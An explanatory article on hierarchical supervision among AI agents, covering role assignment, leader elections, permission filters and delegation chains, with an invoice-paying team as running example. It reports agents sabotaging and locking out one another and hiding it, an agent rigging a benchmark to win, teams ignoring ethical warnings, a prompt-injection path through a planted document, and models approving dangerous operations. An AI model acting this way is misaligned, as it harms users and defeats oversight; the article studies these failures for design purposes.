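# Hierarchical supervision among AI agents: assigning roles, rotating leadership and verifying accountability

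## What it means for one AI agent to supervise another

In hierarchical supervision among AI agents, some agents direct, review or approve the work of others, usually on behalf of a person or a company. Designers have borrowed many of its methods from human organizations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian Government, that organizations have long had to coordinate imperfect people. To do so, they limit what each position may do, keep audit trails, and prevent anyone from both starting and approving a consequential action. Much of this carries over to software, but some does not, because nobody can sack or sue an AI agent and because a language model responds to orders differently from an ordinary program.

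An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop until it finishes a task. Reid and colleagues divide the loop into three steps, in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools and observes the outcome. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as more text. In a multi-agent system, several agents run and can affect what the others do or know. They may all be copies of one model, but each copy behaves as a separate agent because it has its own context (the text it is working from).

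### Why split the work

A single agent can take in only so much text at once and does its tasks one after another. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an early commercial system that addresses both limits. A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents, which search in parallel, each with its own context, and send back condensed findings. Asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the agents divided up the list and succeeded, while a single agent searching step by step failed. The multi-agent system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test.

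This used many more tokens, the word fragments by which developers meter and price a model's work. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while agents in general used about four times as many. Anthropic also warned that teams were a poor fit for tasks where every agent needs the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another, and gave most coding as an example.

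Those were 2025 models, and the warning about coding is now out of date. By November 2026 Anthropic had used more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system with drivers, windows and an installer, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Another run of about the same size is more useful here because its organization is documented. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, some lemmas from an earlier attempt, and one piece of structure, a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. The lead was instructed to split the problem and hand out the parts, and the helpers were instructed to expect work from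 the lead and check with it if a task was unclear.

A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how the lead directed its helpers. In the first ten minutes it set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It then gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. After 27 minutes the team had proved three statements, and the lead shelved 47 that the helpers thought too hard for the time available and moved nearly everyone to the other ten. The hierarchy later loosened a good deal, as helpers began to create and claim subtasks without waiting for orders, but the lead could still redeploy them. Near the end, with one very hard result outstanding, it sent about 750 helpers, three quarters of the team, to work on that result, and they broke it into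 2,418 pieces.

Teams like these are still unusual. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another, with coding tools the main exception.

The standard argument for having a lead agent, given in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), is that settled authority and fixed channels of communication reduce indecision in a team of equals. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a defined input and output, but have difficulty when they meet as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each served a different user. When the agents shared a budget, naming a team leader and setting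 clear priorities improved results. But in all four test environments, the group did better still with a single agent serving everyone, which suggests asking first whether a job needs a team.

### Roles, links and kinds of supervision

A role is a named position, with its duties and permissions, that different agents can fill. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give manager, worker and critic as a typical set. A supervisor is an agent whose role includes directing, reviewing or approving other agents' work; engineers also call it a lead, manager or orchestrator. A subordinate takes tasks from a supervisor and reports to it. An agent in the middle of a large team's hierarchy is usually both a supervisor and a subordinate.

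An authority link connects two roles when a directive from one obliges the other to act. This is much stronger than being able to talk to a worker. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compares flat and hierarchical organization using two teams that differ in a single link. In the flat team, the manager could comment on a worker's output, but the worker could ignore the comment. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject the output, and the worker then had to revise it.

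Supervision itself covers several activities that are easy to run together:

- Directing happens before the work: the supervisor decides who does what, and perhaps how.
- Reviewing means judging a piece of work against some standard. On its own a review is an opinion.
- Approving is the decision that lets an action take effect. Without it the action does not happen.
- Auditing means examining the record of what the others did, including what they approved, from a position outside their chain of command.

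One agent can do several of these, or do one without another, as when it rubber-stamps work by approving it without review. In the Fermat run, the lead directed the work but did not have to judge the mathematics, because a statement counted as proved only when Lean's checker accepted it. Anthropic also had a classifier check every command and file edit before it ran, which is a kind of approval, and had a separate monitor go through the team's actions offline, which is a kind of audit. Most jobs have no check as dependable as a proof checker, so some agent has to judge the work.

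### Where the vocabulary comes from

Researchers were dividing work among programs long before language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how a network of computers can share out tasks by negotiating, with no central controller. A machine with a task to assign broadcasts a short description of it, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Idle machines rank the announcements they receive and bid on the one that suits them best. The announcing machine then ranks the bids and awards the contract.

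Smith's example is a network of sensors that tracks vehicles. Machine 25 has processing power but no sensors, and announces that it needs signal data from its area. Machine 42 replies with its position and a list of its three sensors, and machine 25 awards it a contract to use two of them.

The announcer becomes the manager, which monitors the task and processes the results, and the bidder becomes the contractor, which carries it out. Smith insisted that these are only roles, and that any machine can take either. Most hold both at once, since a contractor may split its task and award the pieces to others. The contracts create a hierarchy that lasts only until they end. The contractor sends interim and final reports, and the manager can terminate the contract, which also ends any subcontracts. If a manager skips the bidding and assigns a task directly to a machine, that machine may refuse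 and give its reason. The protocol has no message specifically for sending finished work back for revision, the power that managers in today's agent teams use most visibly.

Contract Net describes how a hierarchy forms. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) presents MOISE+, a language for specifying a hierarchy in advance. A MOISE+ specification has three parts: structural, functional and deontic.

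The structural part lists roles, groups and links. A role is a set of constraints that an agent accepts when it joins a group in that role. Links come in three strengths: acquaintance (one role may hold information about another), communication and authority. Each stronger link implies the weaker ones, so for any roles $a$ and $b$

$$link(a,b,aut) \Rightarrow link(a,b,com) \Rightarrow link(a,b,acq).$$

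Two roles are incompatible unless the designer declares otherwise. In Hübner and colleagues' example of a soccer team, the leader may also play as a back because the specification allows that pairing. A designer can use this default to enforce separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action, by not declaring the proposer and approver roles compatible.

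The functional part is a tree of goals, which the designer bundles into missions that an agent can commit to. The deontic part connects roles to missions through duties and permissions. An entry $obl(\rho, m, t)$ means that an agent in role $\rho$ must commit to mission $m$ during the periods $t$, and $per(\rho, m, t)$ means only that it may. In the soccer team, the goalkeeper has permission to launch the plan for scoring a goal. Once it does, the backs, middles and attackers are obliged to take up their parts. The goalkeeper can therefore put the others to work without being their leader. Hübner and colleagues left out how an agent comes to obey or ignore these rules.

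A designer can't use either scheme to decide whether a hierarchy is the right choice. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, compared nine forms of organization: hierarchies, holarchies (nested units, each a whole made of smaller wholes), coalitions, teams, congregations, societies, federations, markets and matrix organizations. Each had strengths and weaknesses, and the choice could measurably affect performance. According to Agachan and colleagues, the field's settled view is that no form is best in every environment.

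### What language models changed

Most of this vocabulary still applies, but subordinate agents now respond to instructions differently. In the older systems, a programmer fixed in code how each component would respond, so the component received a task and returned a result. When a supervisor sends an instruction to a language model, the instruction becomes part of the text from which the model writes everything that follows. Agachan and colleagues therefore distinguish between the task an instruction passes on and its effect on what the model writes. They conclude that results from the older systems may not hold for the new ones.

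Suppose a supervisor writes to a worker, "Urgent, long-standing supplier, please confirm the amount." A conventional program would extract only the command to check the amount. A language model also processes the words "urgent" and "long-standing supplier", and may check the rest of the invoice less carefully as a result. Vague instructions can cause problems too. When the lead agent in Anthropic's research system told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

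Giving one agent authority over another also does not guarantee obedience. In the hierarchical team that Agachan and colleagues built, a worker that ignored a directive would have faced no penalty, so any compliance they saw came from the way the model responds to commanding language. Designers can quickly write an obligation into a prompt, but ensuring that the worker meets it takes further work.

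### Seven agents that pay invoices

For example, a company might have its supplier invoices handled by seven agents under one human finance officer: a lead, four workers, a reviewer and an auditor. When an invoice arrives, the lead assigns it to a worker, who compares it with the purchase order and proposes how much to pay and to which account. The reviewer approves or blocks the proposal. An approved payment settles after a waiting period, during which the auditor can freeze it. Once it settles, the money can't be recovered. The lead has an authority link to each worker but none to the reviewer or the auditor, because a lead trying to finish quickly could otherwise order the reviewer to approve a payment.

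Suppose an invoice for €18,400 arrives under a familiar supplier's name but with a new account number, which belongs to a fraudster. A worker proposes the payment, the reviewer approves it, the auditor lets it pass, and the money goes to the fraudster.

Authority is permission to decide. Here the reviewer had authority to approve and the auditor to freeze, while the worker could only propose.

For design purposes, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented it. The reviewer could have stopped the payment by blocking it, and the auditor by freezing it, whatever the other agents did. The worker had less power to prevent it, because if it had refused, the lead might have given the invoice to another worker. Researchers call the strict version of this idea counterfactual responsibility. They use it to define several safety properties, including k-oversight, which is based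 on how many agents have this responsibility for each possible harm.

Accountability means having to answer for the outcome and bear the consequences. It is hard to see how any of the seven agents could do this. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. In this company, that party is presumably the finance officer, who may never have seen the invoice. Having a person take the blame for decisions the agents make is tolerable only if that person can find out what the agents are doing.

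A bad payment can also go through without a bad agent. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports on a study by Anthropic and the MATS research program that compared teams with single agents in 12 simulated business and software tasks. In one task, a bank wanted to raise its margins with new loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, which it identified as predatory lending, and scored 0.1 out of 1 for business results and 1.0 for ethics. The team drew up a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 and 0.35. The researchers blamed the division of labor, because agents with narrow jobs focused on their own part and some ignored messages from colleagues that raised ethical concerns. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two earlier models, so the problem isn't inevitable, but it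 could easily occur with the €18,400. The worker checks the amount and the reviewer checks that the paperwork is complete, but neither is responsible for asking why the account number changed.

Anyone setting up such a team has to decide which agent gets which role and when a role, particularly the lead's, passes to another agent. They also have to decide who answers for a wrong payment and how the finance officer, or an outsider, could check that the reviewer is really reviewing.

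## How roles are assigned and a leader is chosen

An agent can get its role from a person who sets up the team in advance, from another agent that creates it, from evidence of what it does well, or from a vote. Teams often combine these methods. For example, a designer may write the role descriptions and let the lead agent decide how many agents should fill them.

### Roles that a designer assigns

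The designer writes a description of each role and picks a model to fill it. For the invoice team, the finance officer's staff might write that the reviewer compares each proposal with the purchase order and blocks any new account number that the supplier has not confirmed. The harness puts this text into the reviewer's context whenever it starts the agent. The agents don't have to negotiate their roles, and the finance officer knows before the first invoice arrives which of them can approve a payment.

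The designer has to foresee which roles the job will need, and giving an agent a job title may have little effect. Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. In some runs it told them which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. Neither this nor naming one agent chief executive made much difference. The games were bad in every version, which Anthropic attributes to the models' poor taste in games.

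### Roles that the creating agent assigns

In many systems, the lead agent exists first and creates the rest of the team. In Anthropic's research system, for example, the user submits a task, and the lead decides what helpers it needs and writes their instructions. Claude Code, a coding tool, has an experimental feature called agent teams that works the same way. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the session that the user opens becomes the lead. It creates the other agents, called teammates, and gives each a name and an opening prompt. A teammate loads the project's standing instructions but not the lead's conversation with the user, so it misses anything from that conversation that the lead leaves out of the prompt.

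The user can also define a reusable role, such as a security reviewer, and ask the lead to create a teammate from the definition. Claude Code adds the definition's instructions to its standard ones if the teammate runs inside the lead's terminal window, but this display setting matters because the definition replaces the standard instructions if the teammate has its own pane.

The lead breaks the job into tasks on a shared list. It can assign a task to a particular teammate, or a teammate that has finished its task can take the next free one. A file lock stops two teammates from taking the same task. A task that depends on another can't be taken until the other is complete.

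Three limits determine what kind of hierarchy a user can build:

- The lead is fixed. The main session leads for as long as it lasts, and the user can't promote a teammate or transfer leadership.
- Teams don't nest. Teammates can't create teammates of their own, and each session has exactly one team. A teammate can still run subagents, but they don't join the team.
- Teammates start with the lead's permission mode, the setting for what an agent may do without asking the user. The one exception is a mode that allows only tools the user has approved beforehand, which teammates don't inherit. The user can change a teammate's mode later but can't choose a separate one for it at creation. If the user has switched off permission checks for the lead, every teammate starts without them too.

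A fixed lead is simple, but the whole team depends on one session. When a user resumes an interrupted session, Claude Code does not restore teammates that ran inside the lead's window, and the lead may send messages to agents that no longer exist. Anthropic warns that a lead sometimes starts doing the tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates, or concludes too early that the team has finished. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which holds up every task that depends on it.

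The lead also supervises less than its name suggests. A user can have a teammate send the lead a plan for approval before making changes, but Claude Code approves the plan in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. Approval is therefore not evidence that a second agent read the plan, though the teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. To get a real check, the user can attach a script that runs when a teammate marks a task complete and can reject the completion. The lead can only request that a teammate shut down, and the teammate may reject the request with an explanation, but the user can stop a teammate directly.

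The main problem with this method for the invoice team is that the lead would create its own reviewer and auditor. It would write their opening prompts and, because its goal is to get the invoices paid, might tell the reviewer to concentrate on arithmetic. Both agents would also start with the lead's permission mode. The company could let the lead create the four workers, but it would do better to start the reviewer and auditor separately, with instructions the lead can't edit.

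### Roles that follow skill or confidence

Another approach gives each role to the agent best able to fill it. This requires evidence of ability, which might be the agent's past results, its description of itself, or its stated confidence.

Robots are a favorable case for assigning roles, because their abilities plainly differ. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built teams from four kinds of robot, each run by a language model: a fixed arm, a wheeled robot that can only travel and report, a wheeled robot with an arm, and a drone. The robots start out knowing nothing about each other. Each writes a description of itself based on its list of capabilities, its first view of the scene and the task. After reading the other descriptions, each proposes a division of labor. A robot that overstates its abilities will soon fail at something, and the system reports the failure and its cause,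 for example that the robot can't reach a high shelf.

Software agents are harder to tell apart. If all four invoice workers are copies of one model, they have the same skills, and only their contexts and tools differ. If they are asked to volunteer for the role that suits them best, all four may choose the same one. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time on a shared programming job, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

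Copies of an agent can still take on different roles as they work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with identical prompts searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, sharing a forum and reviewing each other's findings. They built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws, while agents that Anthropic had assigned to separate parts of the code found 21. However, the 45 agents used about four times as many tokens and searched more widely, and the cost per flaw was similar within the parts of the code that both groups covered. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, which is a good reason to use both methods.

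An agent's claims about itself are weaker evidence than a record, because other agents tend to believe them. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent got no warning that any scout might lie. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them carefully. As the lying increased, the accuracy of two Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while the stronger Mythos 5 held at about 0.85. An agent that exaggerated its skill at reading foreign invoices could probably fool many other agents in the same way.

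The company could instead count how often the reviewer sends back each worker's proposals, and give difficult invoices to the worker with the fewest returns. That would be an improvement, but a worker that had seen only easy invoices would have the best record. The company also couldn't tell from the count which worker would lead well, since dividing up work is a different skill from doing it.

### Roles that agents fill by voting

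An election has to produce exactly one leader. If two agents in the invoice team both act as leader, which engineers call a split brain, each may assign the same invoice to a different worker, and the company pays it twice. If no agent acts as leader, the invoice stays unassigned.

*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents in a network can elect a single leader when each can send messages only to its neighbors. In each round, all agents write at the same time, and they read the replies one round later. An election lasts $2D+1$ rounds, where $D$ is the number of steps between the two agents farthest apart. Each agent is then asked whether it is the leader, and the run counts as solved only if exactly one says yes.

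Every agent has a unique name, so the agents could easily choose a leader by agreeing that the first name in alphabetical order wins. Each would keep passing on the alphabetically earliest name it had heard, and after $D$ rounds they would all know the winner. The hard part is agreeing on this rule, or any other, when no agent has the job of proposing one.

On networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every leader election and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 96%, while Llama 4 Maverick solved 56% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 19%. Across the benchmark's five tasks, success generally fell as the networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues also tested an inexpensive model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on networks of 20 to 100 agents. It had solved 69% of elections on the smaller networks, but at 100 agents its success was close to zero on every task.

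These were early-2025 models, and the better ones never attempted the larger networks, so the collapse is not good evidence about current models. The reasons for failure are more useful. Some groups agreed on a method too late to carry it out. In others, an agent chose a method and followed it without telling its neighbors. Agents also generally accepted what their neighbors told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem avoided these problems because Anthropic had named the lead.

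The robots built by Yu and colleagues have an easier task, since all of them can hear all the others, and the designers fixed the voting procedure. Along with its plan, each robot gives a short campaign speech. Each then casts one vote. In round $k$, candidate $r$ receives

$$s_r^{(k)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[v_i^{(k)}=r\big]$$

votes, where $v_i^{(k)}$ is the choice of robot $i$ and the bracket counts 1 when that choice is $r$. A candidate with more votes than any other wins, even without a majority. If the top candidates tie, the robots see the counts and vote again, up to a set number of rounds. If they are still deadlocked, a separate referee model reads the plans and the voting history and picks the leader.

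The procedure therefore always ends with one leader, though an outsider appoints it as a last resort. The robots vote once, before work starts, and the winner leads until the task is over. Its plan guides the team, but each robot still chooses its own actions. Yu and colleagues report higher success rates than rival systems, but their design also includes regular group discussions, so the results can't be credited to the election alone. They have in mind settings such as disaster response, where robots may lose contact with any central computer. A finance officer, by contrast, can usually be reached and can name a lead faster than seven agents can hold a vote.

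A group can also elect a bad leader. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, studied this using a simulated shared resource, something like the fish in a lake. In each of up to six cycles, eight agents privately decide how much to take. What remains then multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's capacity, and the game ends early if the stock falls below a minimum. The most that each of $k$ agents can take while letting the stock recover fully is

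$$\psi=\max\left(\frac{S\rho-M}{k\rho},\,0\right),$$

where $S$ is the current stock, $\rho$ the growth factor and $M$ the capacity. With a full stock of 100 and the average factor of 2, this comes to 6.25 units. The eight agents take 50 between them, and the other 50 double.

Four of the agents are candidates, and their prompts give them different attitudes. An altruistic candidate puts the group's harvest first, even if it loses out itself, a prosocial one also favors the group, an individualistic one wants a large harvest for itself, and a competitive one wants to do better than the others. Each cycle, the candidates publish their policies, the other four agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Only the winner sees what everyone took. It reports on the harvest, truthfully or not, and opens the discussion. It has no authority link to anyone, so the others can ignore its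 policy.

Across three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6% longer. Part of the gain may come from their makeup, since the leaderless groups had only neutral members, while the others included candidates instructed to care about the group. Voters preferred altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes.

Faulkner and colleagues also ran groups with a single permanent leader, which is closer to what a designer does. These are the averages for eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful:

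| Leader | Total harvest | Cycles survived (of 6) | Equality (1 = equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected each cycle | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

A designer sure of appointing a prosocial leader would have done better here than by holding elections. Appointing a competitive leader was worse than having no leader, although some of the damage came from the leader's own harvest, which averaged nearly 35 units a cycle. Across all the models, total harvest was 16.7% higher with elections than with permanent leaders, but that is relative to the average of all four leader types, including the bad ones. Elections look most useful to a designer who can't tell which candidates are good.

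It is also unclear whether appointing a prosocial leader helps. In a 20-agent game with GPT-4.1, groups that elected a leader from a mostly selfish set of candidates harvested 207 units, compared with 173 under a permanent prosocial leader. Faulkner and colleagues also mention an earlier simulation, Port of Mars, in which less altruistic leaders were better at keeping a colony alive, perhaps because they pressed the others harder to contribute.

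### Voting along family lines

Voters can also respond to things unrelated to the candidates' merits. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents elect a leader, using models from three, four and five families such as Qwen and Gemma. In each round an agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two others. The group succeeded if one candidate won at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. It didn't matter who won, and no agent stood to gain from backing its own family.

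When labels showed which family each agent belonged to, the agents tended to adopt the votes of others with the same label and split along family lines. Del Giudice and colleagues measured how closely the factions matched the labels, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match. Groups without labels scored between 0.02 and 0.08, and groups with labels scored between 0.24 and 0.53. The agents were reacting to the label itself, since the factions mostly followed the labels even when the experimenters shuffled them so that every agent carried a false one. Factions also formed when colors replaced the family names.

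Groups with true labels needed about 1.4 times as many rounds and 1.8 times as many tokens as unlabeled groups. With 9 agents, their success rate was 0.96 times that of unlabeled groups. It was 0.86 times with 12 agents and 0.85 times with 25. The splits also made decisions worse. In a version where the elected leader's answer to a hard science question counted as the group's, labeled groups were right about 10% less often.

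The 75% threshold at least makes a split visible, because factions that won't compromise produce a deadlock. Under the plurality rule that Faulkner and colleagues used, the largest family could probably elect its own candidate every time, and the result would look like an ordinary win. As a simple remedy, Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents while the program that runs them keeps a record for routing and accountability. A company can still run its auditor on a different model from its workers, so that they don't share blind spots, without telling any of them.

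Hiding labels won't help if the voters lack the facts they need. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The information common to all four favored the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. If only one invoice worker had noticed that a popular candidate for lead kept missing changed account numbers, its vote might well make no difference.

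### When nobody is in charge

Agents sometimes organize themselves without anyone setting up a procedure. Del Giudice and colleagues cite an incident, investigated by the evaluation group METR in 2026, in which about 700 of some 1,200 independently launched agents gathered on a shared message board and took on roles and tasks that nobody had designed. Working together is harder for agents with incompatible instructions.

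Anthropic studied such a conflict in August 2026. It asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a machine they could all reach. It told each copy to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth type covered runs that never settled.

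In *When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force (61% and 60%, respectively) or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

The 98% is less reassuring than it sounds, because in some runs Mythos agents locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. A finance department might not be able to wait two hours for its agents to make peace, since payments could settle in the meantime.

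Many of the truces ended well, with the agents cleaning up the damage, explaining the conflict and asking a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which language performed best, although no user had agreed to be bound by the result. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It won, and the losing agents gave up the work their users had asked for.

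An elected lead would have had the same problem. If one manager tells an invoice worker to clear every bill by Friday and another tells the auditor to freeze all payments until the end of the month, whichever agent wins the election still has no right to overrule either manager. The finance officer has to decide whose instruction takes priority, preferably before the agents start work.

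## How permissions limit what each role can do

Once the finance officer has decided what each agent may do, the easiest way to enforce those limits is to write them into the prompt, for example by instructing the reviewer never to approve a payment to an account the supplier hasn't confirmed. The model will usually try to comply, but if it doesn't, the payment goes ahead. A rule in the harness can prevent this, because the model can only request an action, and the harness, which carries actions out, can block it.

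Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent may exceed its authority. It may be overeager and use a password it happened to find, or misjudge how far an action's effects will reach. Someone may have planted instructions in a file it reads, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic blocks the action in all four cases. A prompt is a weak defense because the model may not follow it in any of these cases.

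Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how weakly an instruction restricts what models permit. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were each told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 requested operations five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Their five answers to the same request agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

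The 78.1% is a worst case, because Jing's headline figures count a request for confirmation as permission. Jing assumes that nobody is watching and that the agent will grant its own request. A model that stopped to ask was arguably doing what the prompt told it to, but the assumption is reasonable if the invoice agents run unattended overnight, as they may well do. Jing concludes that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism."

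### Restricting tools by role

The simplest software limit is to withhold a tool. In Claude Code, a user can deny an entire tool, which removes it from the model's context. A narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks only certain uses. According to Anthropic, prompt instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

*Mozi*, a drug discovery system, applies this to a hierarchy. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mozi*, describe a supervisor that plans a project and gives the steps to workers, each with its own prompt and context. A research worker looks things up, and a computation worker runs simulations. Code that the agents can't change filters the list of tools according to role, and it has two settings:

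- Strict mode is for production. A research worker can't start a docking run, an expensive simulation of how a molecule fits into a protein, because its list has no such tool.
- Permissive mode is for debugging, and gives every worker every tool. Only the research worker's prompt then keeps it away from the docking cluster.

A company that left permissive mode on by mistake might not notice for some time that the limits were gone, because its agents would still have the right names and job descriptions.

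Cao and colleagues tested Mozi on 88 drug discovery tasks and compared it with a rival system, Biomni, running on the same model. Mozi got 33 of 54 classification tasks right, while Biomni got 20. On 26 multiple-choice questions, Mozi got 6 right and Biomni got 4. The two systems differ in many ways, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of the tool filter. Filtering may help accuracy as well as safety, since Mozi's computation agent had great difficulty choosing a tool when the list was very long.

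In the invoice team, a worker would get tools for reading invoices and purchase orders and for submitting a proposal, but none for releasing money. No agent would get a tool for editing the supplier records. This prevents a worker from paying the fraudster directly. But the limit is coarse, because a worker that can submit a proposal for €40 can also submit one for €400,000. The filter also doesn't show who gave the worker the job.

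### Tracing a permission back to a person

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a finer limit based on the delegation chain, the sequence of grants by which a person's permission reaches the agent that acts. Each time an agent tries to use a resource, the software checks three things:

1. Some person has permission to use the resource in this way.
2. An unbroken chain of grants leads from that person to the agent, and every grant is still valid.
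3. The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource, such as a department or a project.

In their example, Alice may read a web project's design documents and change its code. She gives a planner agent a grant that expires just before midnight. The planner opens a session in the web department's scope and grants an agent called DocReader permission to read documents and an agent called Copilot permission to write to the code repository. DocReader can then open a design document, because the chain of grants runs from Alice through the planner to DocReader.

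Suppose the document contains a planted instruction to push the code to production. DocReader may try to follow it, but the software will block the push because DocReader has no permission to touch the repository. The attack can still succeed if DocReader passes the instruction on and the planner accepts it, because Copilot can then push the code under its own valid permission.

Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent can't obtain access in any other way. Write $[\![r]\!](o,c)$ for the set of all people and agents that have permission $r$ on resource $o$ in context $c$, which includes things like the time of day. Write $[\![r_D]\!](o,c)$ for those who have it under the company's original rules, before anyone added agents. The theorem states that if an agent $a$ belongs to $[\![r]\!](o,c)$, then there is a person $u$ for whom

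$$u \in [\![r_D]\!](o,c), \qquad u \leadsto_c^{+} a, \qquad \mathrm{Scoped}(a,o,c).$$

The arrow stands for a chain of one or more grants, all valid in context $c$. The last term means the agent has a live session in the resource's scope or in a scope that contains it.

The proof is short because the permission is built out of these same parts:

$$[\![r]\!] = [\![r_D]\!] \cup \big(\text{agents in scope} \cap \text{agents reachable from a permitted person}\big).$$

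The first set contains only the company's existing users and accounts, so an agent must be in the second, which means it must be in scope and at the end of a chain. The chain requirement also gives the finance officer a quick way to stop the team. If she withdraws the lead's grant, every agent below it loses access at the next check, unless another chain still reaches it. Older systems often rely on access tokens, whose contents stay fixed after the tokens are issued.

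The theorem needs six assumptions. Agents must be a separate kind of identity from the company's existing users. Every chain must start with a person, and that person must have the permission under the original rules. If a chain relies on access to a folder, that access must extend to the folder's contents. The remaining two assumptions are technical ones, that the rules aren't circular and that the new names don't clash with old ones.

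The guarantee also holds only if every access goes through the software that checks permissions. It doesn't cover an agent that has obtained the finance officer's password, because the system treats that agent as the officer.

The theorem leaves two gaps that matter for a hierarchy. First, it doesn't show that each grant is narrower than the one before it, and Ibrahim and Li leave it to the designer to define "narrower" for a given business. Second, it requires only that some permitted person starts each chain, and that need not be the person who asked for the work. If the finance officer and the payroll manager share an agent, the proof alone doesn't rule out the agent using the manager's access to do a job for the officer.

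A grant of permission can expire, apply only on the company's network, or limit how far the agent may pass it on. With a depth limit of 0, the recipient can't pass it on. With a limit of 1, the lead could pass its authority to the workers, but they couldn't pass it further.

All this checking takes little time. Ibrahim and Li tested it on artificial data modeled on Google Drive and Slack, and the median check took less than 7 milliseconds even with nearly 800,000 relations in the graph. A few slow checks raised the average to as much as 2.2 times its level without agents.

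### Rating a chain by its weakest member

The agent at the end of a valid chain may still be unfit for the job. For example, the lead might pass a large, complicated invoice to a worker that handles small ones well but gives in to anyone who claims to be the chief executive.

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes to give each agent a tier based on three kinds of test: whether it keeps to its constraints, whether it resists fabricated information, and whether it changes its behavior when it should. Its lowest result sets its tier, so an agent can't make up for ignoring constraints by being good at spotting fabrications. The same rule then applies to a chain of agents $A_1$ to $A_m$:

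$$f_{\text{chain}}(A_1,\dots,A_m)=\min_{1\le j\le m} f(R(A_j)),$$

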